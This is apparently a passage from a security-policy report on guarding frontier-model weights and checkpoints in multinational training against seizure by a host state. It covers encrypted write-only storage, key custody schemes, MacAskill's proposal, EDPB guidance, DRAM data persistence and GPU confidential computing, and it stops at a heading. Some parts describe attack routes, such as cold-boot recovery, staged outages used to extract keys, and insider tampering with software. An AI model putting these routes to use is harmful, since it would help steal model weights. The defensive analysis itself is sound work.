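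Disk encryption can be weaker still. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that when a customer attaches an encrypted disk volume to a server, the server's hardware gets the data key and keeps it for as long as the volume is attached. If the customer then disables the outer key, the server can still read and write to the volume. AWS notes that a volume can run this way for months without contacting the key service. A host state that seizes the servers while they are running might therefore not need to request any keys.

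### Sites that can only write

A site can save encrypted checkpoints without being able to decrypt them. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. If the site encrypts each checkpoint with a data key, encrypts that data key with a public key whose private key is held abroad, and then deletes the unencrypted data key, neither the site nor a host state that later takes it over can read the saved checkpoint.

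Such a write-only site can save checkpoints without contacting anyone, so it can continue for days if the international links go down. It also has no standing permission to decrypt, which a captor could otherwise use. Each restore therefore needs a separate decision by the *key custodian*, the person, body or country that holds the private key.

The cloud products don't support this directly. Google Cloud's external keys can sign data and do symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. AWS's external keys are symmetric only. Operators who want true write-only sites must add the public-key step to their own checkpointing software, which is a small job compared with running the rest of the system.

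AWS's product allows an approximation, because it sends separate requests for encryption and decryption to a program the customer controls. The customer could accept every encryption request and hold decryption requests until a person approves them. But the site would then need a working link to the custodian for every save.

Distance is another limitation, since AWS and Google both advise keeping the key manager close to their data centres. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less, which the speed of light in fibre limits to a distance of 3,500 km at most. A custodian in a neighbouring country would usually be close enough, but one across the Atlantic wouldn't. The advice suits services that request keys constantly. For a checkpoint, even a full second's delay would hardly matter, so operators who write their own software can ignore the limit.

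### One save and one restore

At a write-only site, a save would go as follows:

1. Each server copies its part of the training state from the accelerators to host memory.
2. It generates a random data key and encrypts the copy before writing anything to disk.
3. It wraps the data key with the custodian's public key and stores the result beside the ciphertext.
4. It deletes the data key and the readable copy from host memory.

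Suppose the site then loses power, and everything in its memory disappears. To restore the checkpoint:

1. Each server sends its wrapped data key to the custodian. The ciphertext stays on the site's disks.
2. The custodian decides whether the request is genuine. If so, the hardware module unwraps the data keys.
3. The custodian encrypts each data key again, so that only the server that asked for it can read it, and sends it back.
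4. The servers decrypt the checkpoint into host memory, load it onto the accelerators and delete the data keys.

| Moment | Readable training state at the site | Keys at the site |
|---|---|---|
| During training | In accelerator memory | Public key |
| During a save | In accelerator and host memory | Public key, and data keys in memory |
| After a save | In accelerator memory | Public key, and wrapped data keys on disk |
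| Power is off | None | Public key and wrapped data keys on disk |
| During a restore | In host memory, then accelerator memory | Data keys in memory |
| After a restore | In accelerator memory | Public key, and wrapped data keys on disk |

The table assumes that the site trains the whole model and that its software deletes what it should. A site that keeps spare copies in host memory, as TierCheck does, always has readable state there. Operators must also stop the servers from writing parts of their memory to disk, which many systems do when a program crashes.

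The 96 data keys total about 3 kB, and releasing them puts 14 TB of readable training state back on the host's territory. The custodian can refuse the next request, but it can't undo the release or tell whether someone copied the keys or the decrypted state. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) points out that nobody can recall model weights once they have left the developer's control.

A host state could exploit this by quietly seizing a site, cutting the power, and having the staff report an ordinary outage and ask for the keys. The custodian therefore needs evidence from outside the site that the operators are still in control, such as a call to staff who have left the country or a visit by an inspector. Some hardware allows the custodian to verify remotely what software it is running, but not who has physical control of it.

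These checks needn't slow the run much, even if custodians have a person review every request, because most failures destroy only one machine's memory and a neighbouring machine can replace the lost part. If one site a month needed a key and waited an hour for approval, the run would lose about 0.03% of its computing time. A full day's wait would raise the loss to 0.8%, or to 3.3% if all four sites had to wait.

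Two measures limit what each key release exposes. If every checkpoint has its own data keys, the custodian can release the keys to one checkpoint without opening the others. If the sites split the model's layers between them, each site needs only the keys for its own 3.5 TB quarter of the checkpoint.

The same rules have to cover transfers between sites. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a returning site gets the training state from a healthy site rather than from a stored checkpoint. A host state that had staged an outage could rejoin the run and receive all the weights and optimizer state over the network without the custodian ever getting a request. The healthy sites should therefore wait for the custodian's approval before sending a returning site anything.

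### Who should hold the key

The simplest custodian is the company that runs the training. It knows when a site has really failed and can respond within minutes. But it may have employees and property in the host state, whose government can use them to put pressure on the company. The government of the company's home country may also be able to order it to decrypt the checkpoints. If the four countries joined the run as equals, three of them may not want the fourth to have that power.

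Giving the key to one foreign government doesn't divide control either. Suppose country A holds the private key for all four sites. Countries B, C and D can't read the checkpoints on their own soil, which protects them from one another. Country A can read them, because it has both the key and a full encrypted copy at its own site. The other three countries also depend on A for any restore, which it can block, perhaps during an unrelated trade dispute.

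A fifth country with no training site would be a better single custodian, because it would hold no ciphertext to decrypt. It could still block every restore, and it could read everything by cooperating with any one of the four hosts.

The four countries could instead hold keys for each other in a ring, where country 2 holds the key for site 1, country 3 for site 2, and so on. No country can then read its own disks. Countries 1 and 2 together can read the disks at site 1, because country 1 has the ciphertext and country 2 has the key, but countries 1 and 3 together can't read the disks at either of their sites. If any one country is lost, the others can still decrypt two stored copies. This needs no special cryptography, but it works only if each site uses different data keys.

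Operators can get more even protection by using secret sharing to require any three of the four governments to cooperate. At each save, a write-only site splits the data key into four shares itself and encrypts each share with a different government's public key. To restore the checkpoint, the site needs three governments to decrypt their shares. The private keys never leave their home countries, and each approval applies to only one checkpoint.

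| Key custodian | Who can read a stored checkpoint | Who can block a restore |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company, or a government that can compel it | The same |
| Country A | Country A alone | Country A alone |
| A fifth country | The fifth country with any one host | The fifth country alone |
| Neighbours in a ring | Two neighbouring countries together | One country, for one site's copy |
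| Any three of four governments | Three countries together | Any two countries |

A threshold on the keys protects the stored checkpoint about as well as the combined schemes of Krawczyk and of Resch and Plank. Full encrypted copies take three times as much disk space as coded fragments, but restoring is faster because each site can read from its own disks once it has the key. At these sizes, the extra disks are probably worth buying.

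Approval by three governments could be slow, especially at night or during a crisis. The governments could agree in advance that their hardware modules will automatically release the newest checkpoint to each site, say, once a month, and require a human decision for anything more. This would be faster but somewhat less secure, because a host state could use the automatic release during a seizure.

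### MacAskill's proposal for an international project

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed something similar for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes and half of the project's computing power. The project would encrypt the model weights "if technically feasible" and give each founding member a part. Two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

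The encryption rule is meant to guard against the United States. MacAskill's example is a US government that takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. The voting rules alone wouldn't prevent this, because a government that has seized the data centres can ignore a vote. The encryption rule also counts countries instead of voting shares, so the US would need five other countries to agree, even though it has a majority of the votes.

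The same rule would allow six of the other eight members to decrypt the weights without the US. The proposal doesn't discuss whether the US would accept this. In a footnote to the newsletter version (Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*), MacAskill doubts that the US would accept another proposed safeguard, kill switches that every founding member could use.

The proposal leaves most of the technical design open. Another footnote suggests "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method" but doesn't specify whether the members would hold shares of the weights or of a key. With Shamir's method, each share of the example's 16-bit weights would be 2 TB, and each share of a key a few dozen bytes. The proposal doesn't mention checkpoints or optimizer state, or state whether the members would have to approve every restart. The draft treaty in the appendix has no clause about encryption.

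The largest gap is that a data centre has to decrypt the weights to train or run the model. Once six members had approved a deployment, readable weights would be in the memory of machines in the US. A government that took over those data centres while they were running wouldn't need anyone's agreement to decrypt the stored copy. Encrypted storage would stop the US only if the machines lost power first, or if the hardware itself kept the weights secret during use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes hardware that could in principle do this for the whole life of a model, but notes that using it for training would require larger infrastructure changes than using it to run finished models.

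MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to pursue this research further. He has also become more hesitant about such a project since he first wrote the proposal. The rule on encrypted weights is best read as a statement of what the members would want, and the engineering still has to be done.

### A legal analogy from European privacy law

European regulators have faced a related question about personal data. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled in *Schrems II* that companies sending personal data abroad must make sure it stays protected from excessive access by foreign governments. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, then issued guidance, *Recommendations 01/2020*, on which technical measures are good enough. The final version (EDPB, 2021) covers seven typical cases.

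In the first case, which resembles an encrypted checkpoint, a company stores a backup with a provider in a country whose government has wide powers to demand data. The EDPB counts encryption as effective protection if the company encrypts the data before sending it, the cipher can resist that government's resources for as long as the data must stay secret, and the software works correctly. Only the company, or someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection, may control the keys.

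When the foreign provider has to work with readable data, however, the EDPB writes that it is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" against excessive government access. Encrypting the data on disk and on the network doesn't help if the provider also has the keys. The EDPB does not rule out that future technology could solve the problem.

A training site fits both cases. The encrypted checkpoint on its disks is like the backup, and the model in its machines' memory is like the data the provider has to read. A country that stores an encrypted backup but does no training would fit only the first case, which is another reason to choose such countries for spare copies.

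Another of the EDPB's cases allows several processors in different countries to work on separate pieces of the data if no piece reveals anything by itself and there is no evidence that the countries' authorities collaborate. Schemes that divide a checkpoint or its key between countries depend on much the same conditions. A further case involves a recipient whom local law protects from government demands, such as a doctor or a lawyer. That protection has to cover the recipient's keys and passwords as well as the data. A treaty could give a training site similar immunity, but a government willing to send soldiers might not respect it.

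The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) criticised the draft because every example of effective protection made the data unreadable to the recipient as well as to the recipient's government. This was a serious objection for companies that wanted to use the data abroad, and it applies at least as strongly to AI training, since a site that can't read the model can't train it.

The comparison is limited because the EDPB was interpreting privacy law and didn't test any system against a real seizure. The EDPB also judges government access by whether it goes beyond what is necessary in a democratic society, while the partners in a training run may object to any access. But its distinction between stored and processed data depends on how computers work, so it holds for model weights too.

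### Lost keys and cut links

A lost private key makes every checkpoint that depends on it unreadable, and neither Google nor AWS can recover data whose external key the customer has lost. AWS warns that for most customers, the risk to availability outweighs the security benefit of external keys. A training run seems better suited to external keys than most workloads because it rarely needs to decrypt. If the custodian disappears while the sites are running, training continues. The operators can immediately switch to a new public key and save a fresh checkpoint, so they lose only the old ones. The run is in danger only if all the sites lose the contents of their memory before that save finishes.

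Custodians can also keep duplicates of the private key in several hardware modules, preferably all on their own territory. A threshold also helps, because if any three of four governments can decrypt together, they can still do so after one government loses its key.

A cut link is less serious for a write-only site, which can still save checkpoints and needs only about 3 kB to restore one. A satellite phone could carry this, or an official could bring it on a memory stick. If a site depends on AWS's or Google's external key service, a cut link may stop it from saving checkpoints as well as restoring them.

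A write-only site also can't test its own checkpoints, so a software bug could produce wrapped keys that don't work and leave months of backups unreadable without anyone noticing. The custodian can check for this without releasing any keys. At each save, the site sends the custodian the wrapped data key and a hash of the data key. The custodian unwraps the key, hashes it and compares the two hashes. This doesn't prove that the ciphertext is intact, so occasional full restores at a trusted site are still worthwhile.

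### Coercing the people with access

Staff at a write-only site can't give the host state a private key they have never had. This protects the data and, to some extent, the staff, since threatening them accomplishes less. But the staff may still control the software. An administrator working for the host state could change it to keep a copy of each data key, write a second checkpoint without encryption, or replace the custodian's public key with the host state's. The custodian's test would catch a simple replacement, because the custodian couldn't unwrap the new keys, but it wouldn't catch a hidden second copy. Write-only storage is therefore much stronger against a sudden seizure than against a host state that has had months to recruit someone.

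Governments can also target the key's custodian. A host state could arrest the company's local employees and demand the key from headquarters. The custodian's own government may be able to demand it by law. The EDPB gives the example of US companies covered by section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which must hand over data in their possession or control, and notes that this may include the keys needed to read it. Moving a key abroad therefore helps only if the government the operators are worried about can't reach it there.

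Dividing the key among governments makes coercion harder, since an adversary has to succeed in several countries at once. Each custodian can also truthfully respond to a threat by saying that it can't decrypt anything alone. But if a host state held hostages from all three partner countries, their governments might still all agree to release the key.

### Waiting for the cipher to fail

A host state that seizes ciphertext can keep it for decades. The EDPB warns that authorities may store encrypted data until they can decrypt it, particularly data encrypted with common public-key methods. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two most widely used public-key methods. AES-256 should be much harder to break, since the best known quantum attack would still need about $2^{128}$ steps.

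In a write-only site, this makes the wrapping the weakest part. The seized disks contain both the ciphertext and the wrapped data keys, so a captor who can break the public-key method gets the data keys without attacking AES. Operators should wrap the keys with a post-quantum method (designed to resist quantum computers). The US standards agency NIST approved ML-KEM for this purpose in 2024. Its largest version adds about 1.6 kB to each wrapped key, or roughly 150 kB for a whole checkpoint. Careful operators could combine it with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have to break both.

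The external key products from Google and AWS wrap data keys with symmetric encryption, which avoids this weakness on disk. The network connection also needs protection in any design, because a host state that records the traffic during a restore and later breaks the connection's encryption may recover the data keys.

What the host state has captured also loses value as the state waits. But an old model could still be useful for studying the developer's methods, or for a dangerous capability that hasn't become widely available by then. Since post-quantum wrapping adds almost no overhead, operators have little reason to rely on the model becoming obsolete in time.

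## What the machines hold in memory while training runs

Encryption protects a checkpoint only while it is on disk. The version in the machines' memory is readable, and it is seconds old instead of half an hour old. A host state that seizes a running site may therefore get the readable data that the operators took care not to store there.

### One training step

Suppose a step of the example run lasts 4.8 seconds. When it starts, the accelerators hold the 16-bit weights, the 32-bit master weights and the two moments. In the forward pass, they run a batch of data through the layers and keep the activations for the backward pass, which takes roughly twice as long. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, using up the activations and producing the gradients. The machines no longer need the gradients once the optimizer has updated the weights and moments.

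| Where | What | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights, master weights, moments | The whole run, changing every step |
| Accelerator memory | Activations | From the forward pass to the backward pass |
| Accelerator memory | Gradients | From the backward pass to the update |
| Host memory | Copies of the training state for saving or recovery | Minutes, or permanently in some systems |
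| Host memory | Program, upcoming training data, credentials, keys in use | As long as the program needs them |
| Local drives | Cached training data, logs, program files, crash dumps | Until someone deletes them |

Only the local drives reliably keep their contents without power. Crash dumps might leave fragments of the training state on them, even at a site that never saves a readable checkpoint.

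If the host state seized the machines in the middle of an update, it would get some weights from one step and some from the next. The weights change so little between consecutive steps that this mix would hardly affect the model.

### Adding it up for one site

Suppose each of the four sites has 3,840 accelerators. With 384 accelerators per replica, as in Simpson's configuration, each site can hold ten replicas of the trillion-parameter model. Each replica needs 16 TB for weights, gradients and optimizer data, plus a varying amount for activations, which the totals below leave out.

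In ordinary data parallelism, the ten replicas take up 160 TB and each contains the full 14 TB training state.

ZeRO-1 is a common way of dividing the optimizer data among a site's replicas. Each replica keeps its own 16-bit weights and gradients, and the replicas split one set of master weights and moments among them. Wang and colleagues say that developers of large runs prefer ZeRO-1 to variants that divide more of the data because it adds less communication. With ZeRO-1, the site uses 52 TB of memory: 20 TB for weights, 20 TB for gradients and 12 TB for optimizer data.

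If the operators split the layers across the four sites, each group of 96 accelerators holds a quarter of the model. The site has room for 40 such groups, which again take up 160 TB, but they all hold the same quarter.

| Layout | Accelerator memory used | Distinct training state in it | Complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 160 TB | 14 TB | 10 |
| Optimizer data divided within the site | 52 TB | 14 TB | 1, plus 9 more sets of 16-bit weights |
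| Layers split across sites | 160 TB | 3.5 TB | 0 |

Dividing the optimizer data among a site's servers doesn't reduce what a host state can capture, but it makes the full copy more fragile. The site has 960 servers, and each holds about 12.5 GB of optimizer data that no other server's accelerators have. If 5% of the servers lose power during the seizure, the host state loses about 5% of the master weights and moments. This would be a small setback, because each piece of the 16-bit weights exists in ten places and the host state would almost certainly still have all of them.

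In ordinary data parallelism, the host state needs to keep only one replica's 96 servers running, a tenth of the site. Newer hardware could reduce the number of machines further. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, has 20.7 TB of memory across 72 GPUs with 288 GB each. That would fit the example's weights, gradients and optimizer data, with 4.7 TB left for activations. The previous rack, the GB300, has 20 TB. The older GB200 rack has 13.4 TB, slightly too little for the whole training state, but it could hold the 12 TB version without the redundant 16-bit weights.

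Operators normally spread a replica over more hardware than this to speed up training. But the same NVIDIA page describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the newest GPUs, and one rack is about 0.2% of such a site. The site's 12 petabytes of accelerator memory could hold more than 800 copies of the example's training state.

### Copies in host memory

A Vera Rubin rack can have up to 54 TB of host memory, which is more than two and a half times its accelerator memory and enough for three copies of the training state. The links between its processors and GPUs have a combined rated speed of 65 TB per second, so copying 14 TB between them should take less than a second. Operators therefore have little reason to limit such copies.

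Saving a checkpoint normally creates one, because the weights would change halfway through if the software wrote them directly from the accelerators during training. When Gaffney and colleagues tested Orbax with a 405-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the copy to host memory took about 13 seconds and the background write to storage 173 seconds. PyTorch's tool needed only 8 seconds to copy but 595 seconds to write. (The 64 GPUs had 2.56 TB of memory between them, so the tests can't have included a full training state at 14 bytes per parameter.)

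If the site encrypts its checkpoints on the host, host memory must first hold a readable copy. How long it stays there depends on the software. A program that encrypted the whole copy at once could delete the readable version within seconds, while one that encrypted each piece just before writing it would keep some of the copy readable until the write was almost finished. In the second case, with a save every 30 minutes and the write times above, readable data would be in host memory for about 10% of the run with Orbax or a third of it with PyTorch. Encrypting on the accelerators before copying would keep readable data out of host memory, but it would slow training somewhat and the accelerators would still hold the unencrypted original.

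Deleting the copy may not remove it immediately either. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) explains that an operating system doesn't clear main memory as soon as a program releases it. The system only guarantees that the next program to use that memory will see zeros. Until then, someone who controls the whole machine may still be able to read the old contents.

Systems built for fast recovery keep a copy all the time. REFT, the system by Wang and colleagues, schedules its copying for moments when the GPUs are idle, and it didn't measurably slow training in a test with a 34-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. With ZeRO-1, no other replica has a backup of a machine's optimizer data, so REFT can have each machine collect its peers' gradients and recompute their optimizer data in its own host memory. If the operators had divided the optimizer data among the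 four countries to limit what each could capture, using this feature between sites would give each country some or all of the others' shares.

Decoupled DiLoCo copies the updated model to host memory after every step. The syncer can then fetch any fragment it needs while the accelerators keep training, and the accelerators don't need room for a second copy. In the example, the host memory at each site would always contain a nearly current model, 2 TB in 16-bit format or 4 TB in 32-bit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes this as a copy of the model, so the moments are probably only in accelerator memory most of the time.

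The syncer maintains the shared version of the weights and the state of the second optimizer, which together would be about 8 TB in the example if both are in 32-bit format. If the operators put the whole syncer in a fifth country because it seemed neutral, that country's government could capture a complete, current model from a building with no accelerators.

Host memory is in some ways a more convenient place to capture the training state than GPU memory. A copy made for saving or recovery comes from a single step and doesn't change, and it can survive a GPU fault or a crash of the training program. Host memory also holds the credentials and encryption keys the site is using.

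### Why storage can't solve this

A storage policy determines what a site writes to disk, but the site still needs its working data in memory to do its share of the arithmetic. In a live seizure, the host state can therefore capture at least that data. For a site that trains the whole model, that minimum is 14 TB.

The value of reading the memory depends on what the disks hold. If they hold readable full copies, saved every 30 minutes, reading the memory gains the host state roughly half an hour of progress, or 0.02% of a 100-day run, so it might not try. If the disks hold only ciphertext and the keys are abroad, the memory is the only source of a usable model, and the host state has a strong reason to keep the machines running.

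The argument depends on three assumptions, and each could fail.

The machines need readable numbers, because training a frontier model on encrypted weights would be far too slow with known methods. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted data (homomorphic encryption) and on data that several parties hold in secret shares (secure multi-party computation). *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists both among the techniques that researchers have adapted to GPUs, but notes that hardware protection performs better and is easier to deploy.

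Another assumption is that whoever holds a machine can read its memory. Trusted execution environments, which encrypt or isolate memory in hardware, might prevent this. The last assumption is that the machines stay on long enough for the host state to copy their memory.

### Sites that look like exceptions

A site with only a quarter of the layers holds 3.5 TB and can't run the model. It exposes less because it needs less for its computation. Unlike changing what a site stores, changing what it computes gives real protection against live seizure.

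But a site may receive the rest of the model for other reasons. Developers regularly test a model during training, and a test needs every layer. If they load the whole model at one site, that site's host could capture all the weights during the test. They could instead run tests through the same four-site pipeline, or in a country they trust with all the weights. The pipeline's ordinary traffic also leaks information, because the gradients a site receives show how the later layers respond to small changes in its output. Someone who recorded these gradients for months might be able to train a substitute for the missing layers more cheaply, though no one seems to have published a measurement of how much this would help.

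ZeRO-3, the most thorough ZeRO variant, divides the weights as well as the optimizer data. If it were applied across the four countries, each site would hold a quarter of every matrix. The site would fetch the other three quarters just before computing a layer and discard them afterwards. A copy of its memory at one instant would contain 3.5 TB of training state and the fetched parts of a few layers.

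But over a full step, every layer passes through every site. An insider who kept the borrowed pieces for one 4.8-second step would have all 2 TB of the 16-bit weights. This layout would also need fast links, because each site would have to fetch 1.5 TB for the forward pass and usually again for the backward pass. With both fetches, the traffic averages 5 Tbit/s before counting gradients.

*A site that only generates text.* Many developers follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Some sites could be used only to produce these answers. They would not need master weights or moments, so a live seizure would yield 2 TB instead of 14 TB, but those 2 TB would still be a working model.

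*A site between jobs.* When a job ends, its data may stay in memory until something overwrites it. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2016 that GPUs of the time did not clear their memory between programs. From an ordinary user account, they recovered images and text left behind by Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and other programs, including readable web addresses. They could also recover data left by another virtual machine, because the GPU stayed powered on when one customer's virtual machine shut down and another's started.

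That result is ten years old. Wang and Oswald describe leftover memory as a weakness that GPUs have historically had and processors mostly haven't, and say that GPU security is still evolving. There seems to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 of whether current data-centre GPUs clear their memory between jobs, so it's unclear whether the old result applies to them.

The timing of the clearing also affects what a host state can capture. A system that clears memory at the start of the next job protects one customer from another but leaves the data in place while the machine is idle. Operators should assume an idle site still holds the last job's training state unless they have cleared the memory or switched the machines off for long enough.

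If a country hosts only a backup site, which stores checkpoints that other sites have encrypted, neither a live nor a cold seizure yields anything usable. This is the only clear case where storage policy alone determines what the host state gets. This changes if the operators restore a checkpoint there to test it, or send the site accelerators and have it take over from a lost site.

### Saving the state of a running job

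The software that runs the job can already save the memory of thousands of machines, so reading it doesn't require a forensic project. With Orbax, saving took about three minutes in the 405-billion-parameter test.

A host state with control of the training program could therefore obtain an ordinary readable checkpoint without having to interpret raw memory. Getting that control while the machines are still on is difficult, and would probably require passwords or cooperative staff. The operators abroad may also notice and try to stop the job. Even if they succeed, the data can remain in memory while the power stays on, as it does between jobs, so the state may still be able to capture it.

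### How long memory lasts without power

Host memory and accelerator memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Those intervals are short enough to protect the cells that leak fastest. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that the vast majority of cells keep their charge for more than 256 milliseconds, and that this retention time falls exponentially as the temperature rises.

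Cold memory can therefore hold data much longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment by Halderman and colleagues in which a chip at −50 °C kept 99.9% of its data for minutes. Cold boot attacks use this effect, and encryption keys are a typical target.

Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, measured more recent memory without deliberate cooling. They used accelerator cards with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and DDR4, a common type of server memory, in a public research cloud. They filled 4 GB with known data, stopped the refresh, and checked what was left:

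| Time without refresh | 32-bit words fully intact | Individual bits still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 30–50% | not stated |
| About 18 minutes | Less than 1% | 86% |

In the 18-minute test, one user logged out and another logged in to the same machine. The second user could recover a photograph that the first had left in memory, and it was discoloured but recognisable. The team notes that much older types of memory, DDR1 and DDR2, lost their contents within seconds.

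These errors would damage model weights more than they would a photograph. A 16-bit weight is intact only if all 16 bits survive, so if the errors were spread evenly, roughly 55 to 70% of the weights would be intact at 4 minutes and only about 9% at 18 minutes. In the BF16 format, nine of the bits store the number's sign and rough size, so at 18 minutes about three quarters of the weights would have the wrong sign or be wrong by a factor of two or more, some by an enormous factor. The model wouldn't work then. A captor with several damaged replicas, or an older checkpoint to compare them with, could repair some of the damage.

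The experiment only approximates a power cut, because the cards stayed plugged in and only the refresh stopped. It also used a different type of memory from the LPDDR5X that NVIDIA's current racks use for host memory. Zhang and colleagues' figures are best read as evidence that server memory can hold data for minutes after refresh stops. They don't show how much a captor could recover from a data centre that has lost power, which is harder to estimate, especially because the data would be spread over at least dozens of servers and fading on all of them at once.

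There seems to be no published measurement of how long data survives a power cut in HBM, the memory packaged with the accelerators. The closest evidence is in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), which describes a test that withheld refresh from parts of an HBM2 chip for 64 milliseconds, then for increasingly long periods, until a first bit changed. The test was meant to study the chip's built-in defences, and the time to a first error shows little about when most of the data is gone. The paper also cites a separate study of data retention in HBM2, an older generation than the HBM4 in current racks.

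HBM probably loses its data faster than ordinary memory because it runs warm. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports an average of about 54 °C for idle HBM2 chips. The Vera Rubin rack's specifications give an inlet temperature of 45 °C, so its chips are unlikely to be much cooler. HBM is also hard to move to another machine because it shares a package with the GPU. These are inferences, so a security plan should not rely on the data lasting any particular number of seconds.

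The uncertainty matters most for sites with encrypted checkpoints. Soldiers who arrive a few hours after the power fails can almost certainly use only the disks, but if they are already in the building when it fails, they might be able to read some of the host memory for several minutes. If the power failed during a save or a restore, that memory could include a 32-byte data key. A key that survived intact, or with few enough errors to correct, would decrypt every part of the checkpoint encrypted with it.

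## Whether hardware can hide memory from the state that holds it

Some processors encrypt their own memory, so that someone who controls the server can't simply read it. If this worked against a government, seizing running machines would yield little more than seizing ones that were powered off. It probably does work against soldiers who arrive without warning. It is less likely to work against a state that has had months to prepare the building and the machines, and the hardware's makers don't claim that it would.

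### What the hardware isolates

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can prove to a remote party what it is running. The usual versions on CPUs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator can shut the virtual machine down but can't read it. This also mostly protects data that lingers in host memory after a power cut, because the data is encrypted and the key is gone.

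GPUs need a different approach because weights have to be readable in the GPU's memory while it computes, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100. The GPU protects the weights with a firewall that keeps the rest of the server out. To test part of it, the team tried to read about 4.2 million locations through which a server normally controls its GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. Data moving between the CPU and the GPU passes through a shared area of host memory, so the sender encrypts it first.

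Confidential mode also limits what can be recovered from an idle GPU. The driver has the GPU erase memory as programs release it, and a reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before anyone else can see it. Older GPUs often left released data in memory. An operator who leaves confidential mode off doesn't get these guarantees.

Gu and colleagues found that some control information, such as queue positions and timing, remains visible to the server's administrator. They didn't find exposed weights, but the NVIDIA software that moves weights is proprietary, so they could only infer how it protects them.

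### One attested key release

Attestation is the procedure by which the hardware proves what it is running. It allows a key custodian abroad to release a key only to software that the partners have approved. Suppose a site has lost power and wants to restore an encrypted checkpoint. For each server, the release could work like this:

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine from an approved disk image, and the CPU records a hash of the image. The GPUs start up with firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
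2. The custodian sends a random number, and the virtual machine creates a temporary key pair.
3. The CPU signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the temporary public key. Each GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a key that derives from a secret built into the chip.
4. The custodian checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the measurements match the approved values.
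5. The custodian's hardware module unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can use it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts its part of the checkpoint in protected memory and sends it to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. With 96 servers of four accelerators each, the custodian has 96 CPU reports and 384 GPU reports to check, and software can do this automatically. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at startup.

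This closes a gap in write-only storage, where a corrupt administrator could secretly alter the checkpointing software. Changing the image changes its hash, and the custodian would refuse the next request. But attestation proves only that the approved software is running. If the approved image lets an administrator log in, or writes crash dumps to an ordinary disk, it will pass every check and still expose the training state. The partners need an image with no such features, which makes faults harder to diagnose.

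A host state that seizes a site and restarts it with the approved image would also pass attestation, so the custodian still needs outside checks on who controls the site.

Relying on hardware is also politically difficult, because the four countries can divide a decryption key among themselves but must all trust the same few chip companies. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, and the standard check of a GPU uses NVIDIA's online services to look up revoked certificates and approved measurements. If the United States were one of the host states, it might be able to compel a company to sign firmware that leaks data, or to revoke the certificates of a partner's machines. The custodian can block unexpected firmware by keeping its own list of approved measurements, but it can't easily tell whether the approved firmware leaks data.

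### Three generations of NVIDIA hardware

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what changed in the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA's current product page covers the newest one, Vera Rubin.

| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
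|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Accelerator memory | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Unresolved | Not stated |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

The links between GPUs matter in training because they carry weights, gradients and activations at every step. Hopper leaves this traffic readable when several GPUs work together. Blackwell encrypts it, but software support came later. In August 2025, the release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still limited a protected virtual machine on the B200 to one GPU. By 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight.

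NVIDIA describes the whole Vera Rubin rack as one security domain. Since one rack can hold a complete replica of the example model, only the traffic between racks would have to leave the domain. NVIDIA also offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" version for AI labs that want to run and verify the machines themselves while someone else owns the infrastructure. This is close to what the four-country run needs, except that NVIDIA has in mind protection from the infrastructure company, not from its government.

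### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

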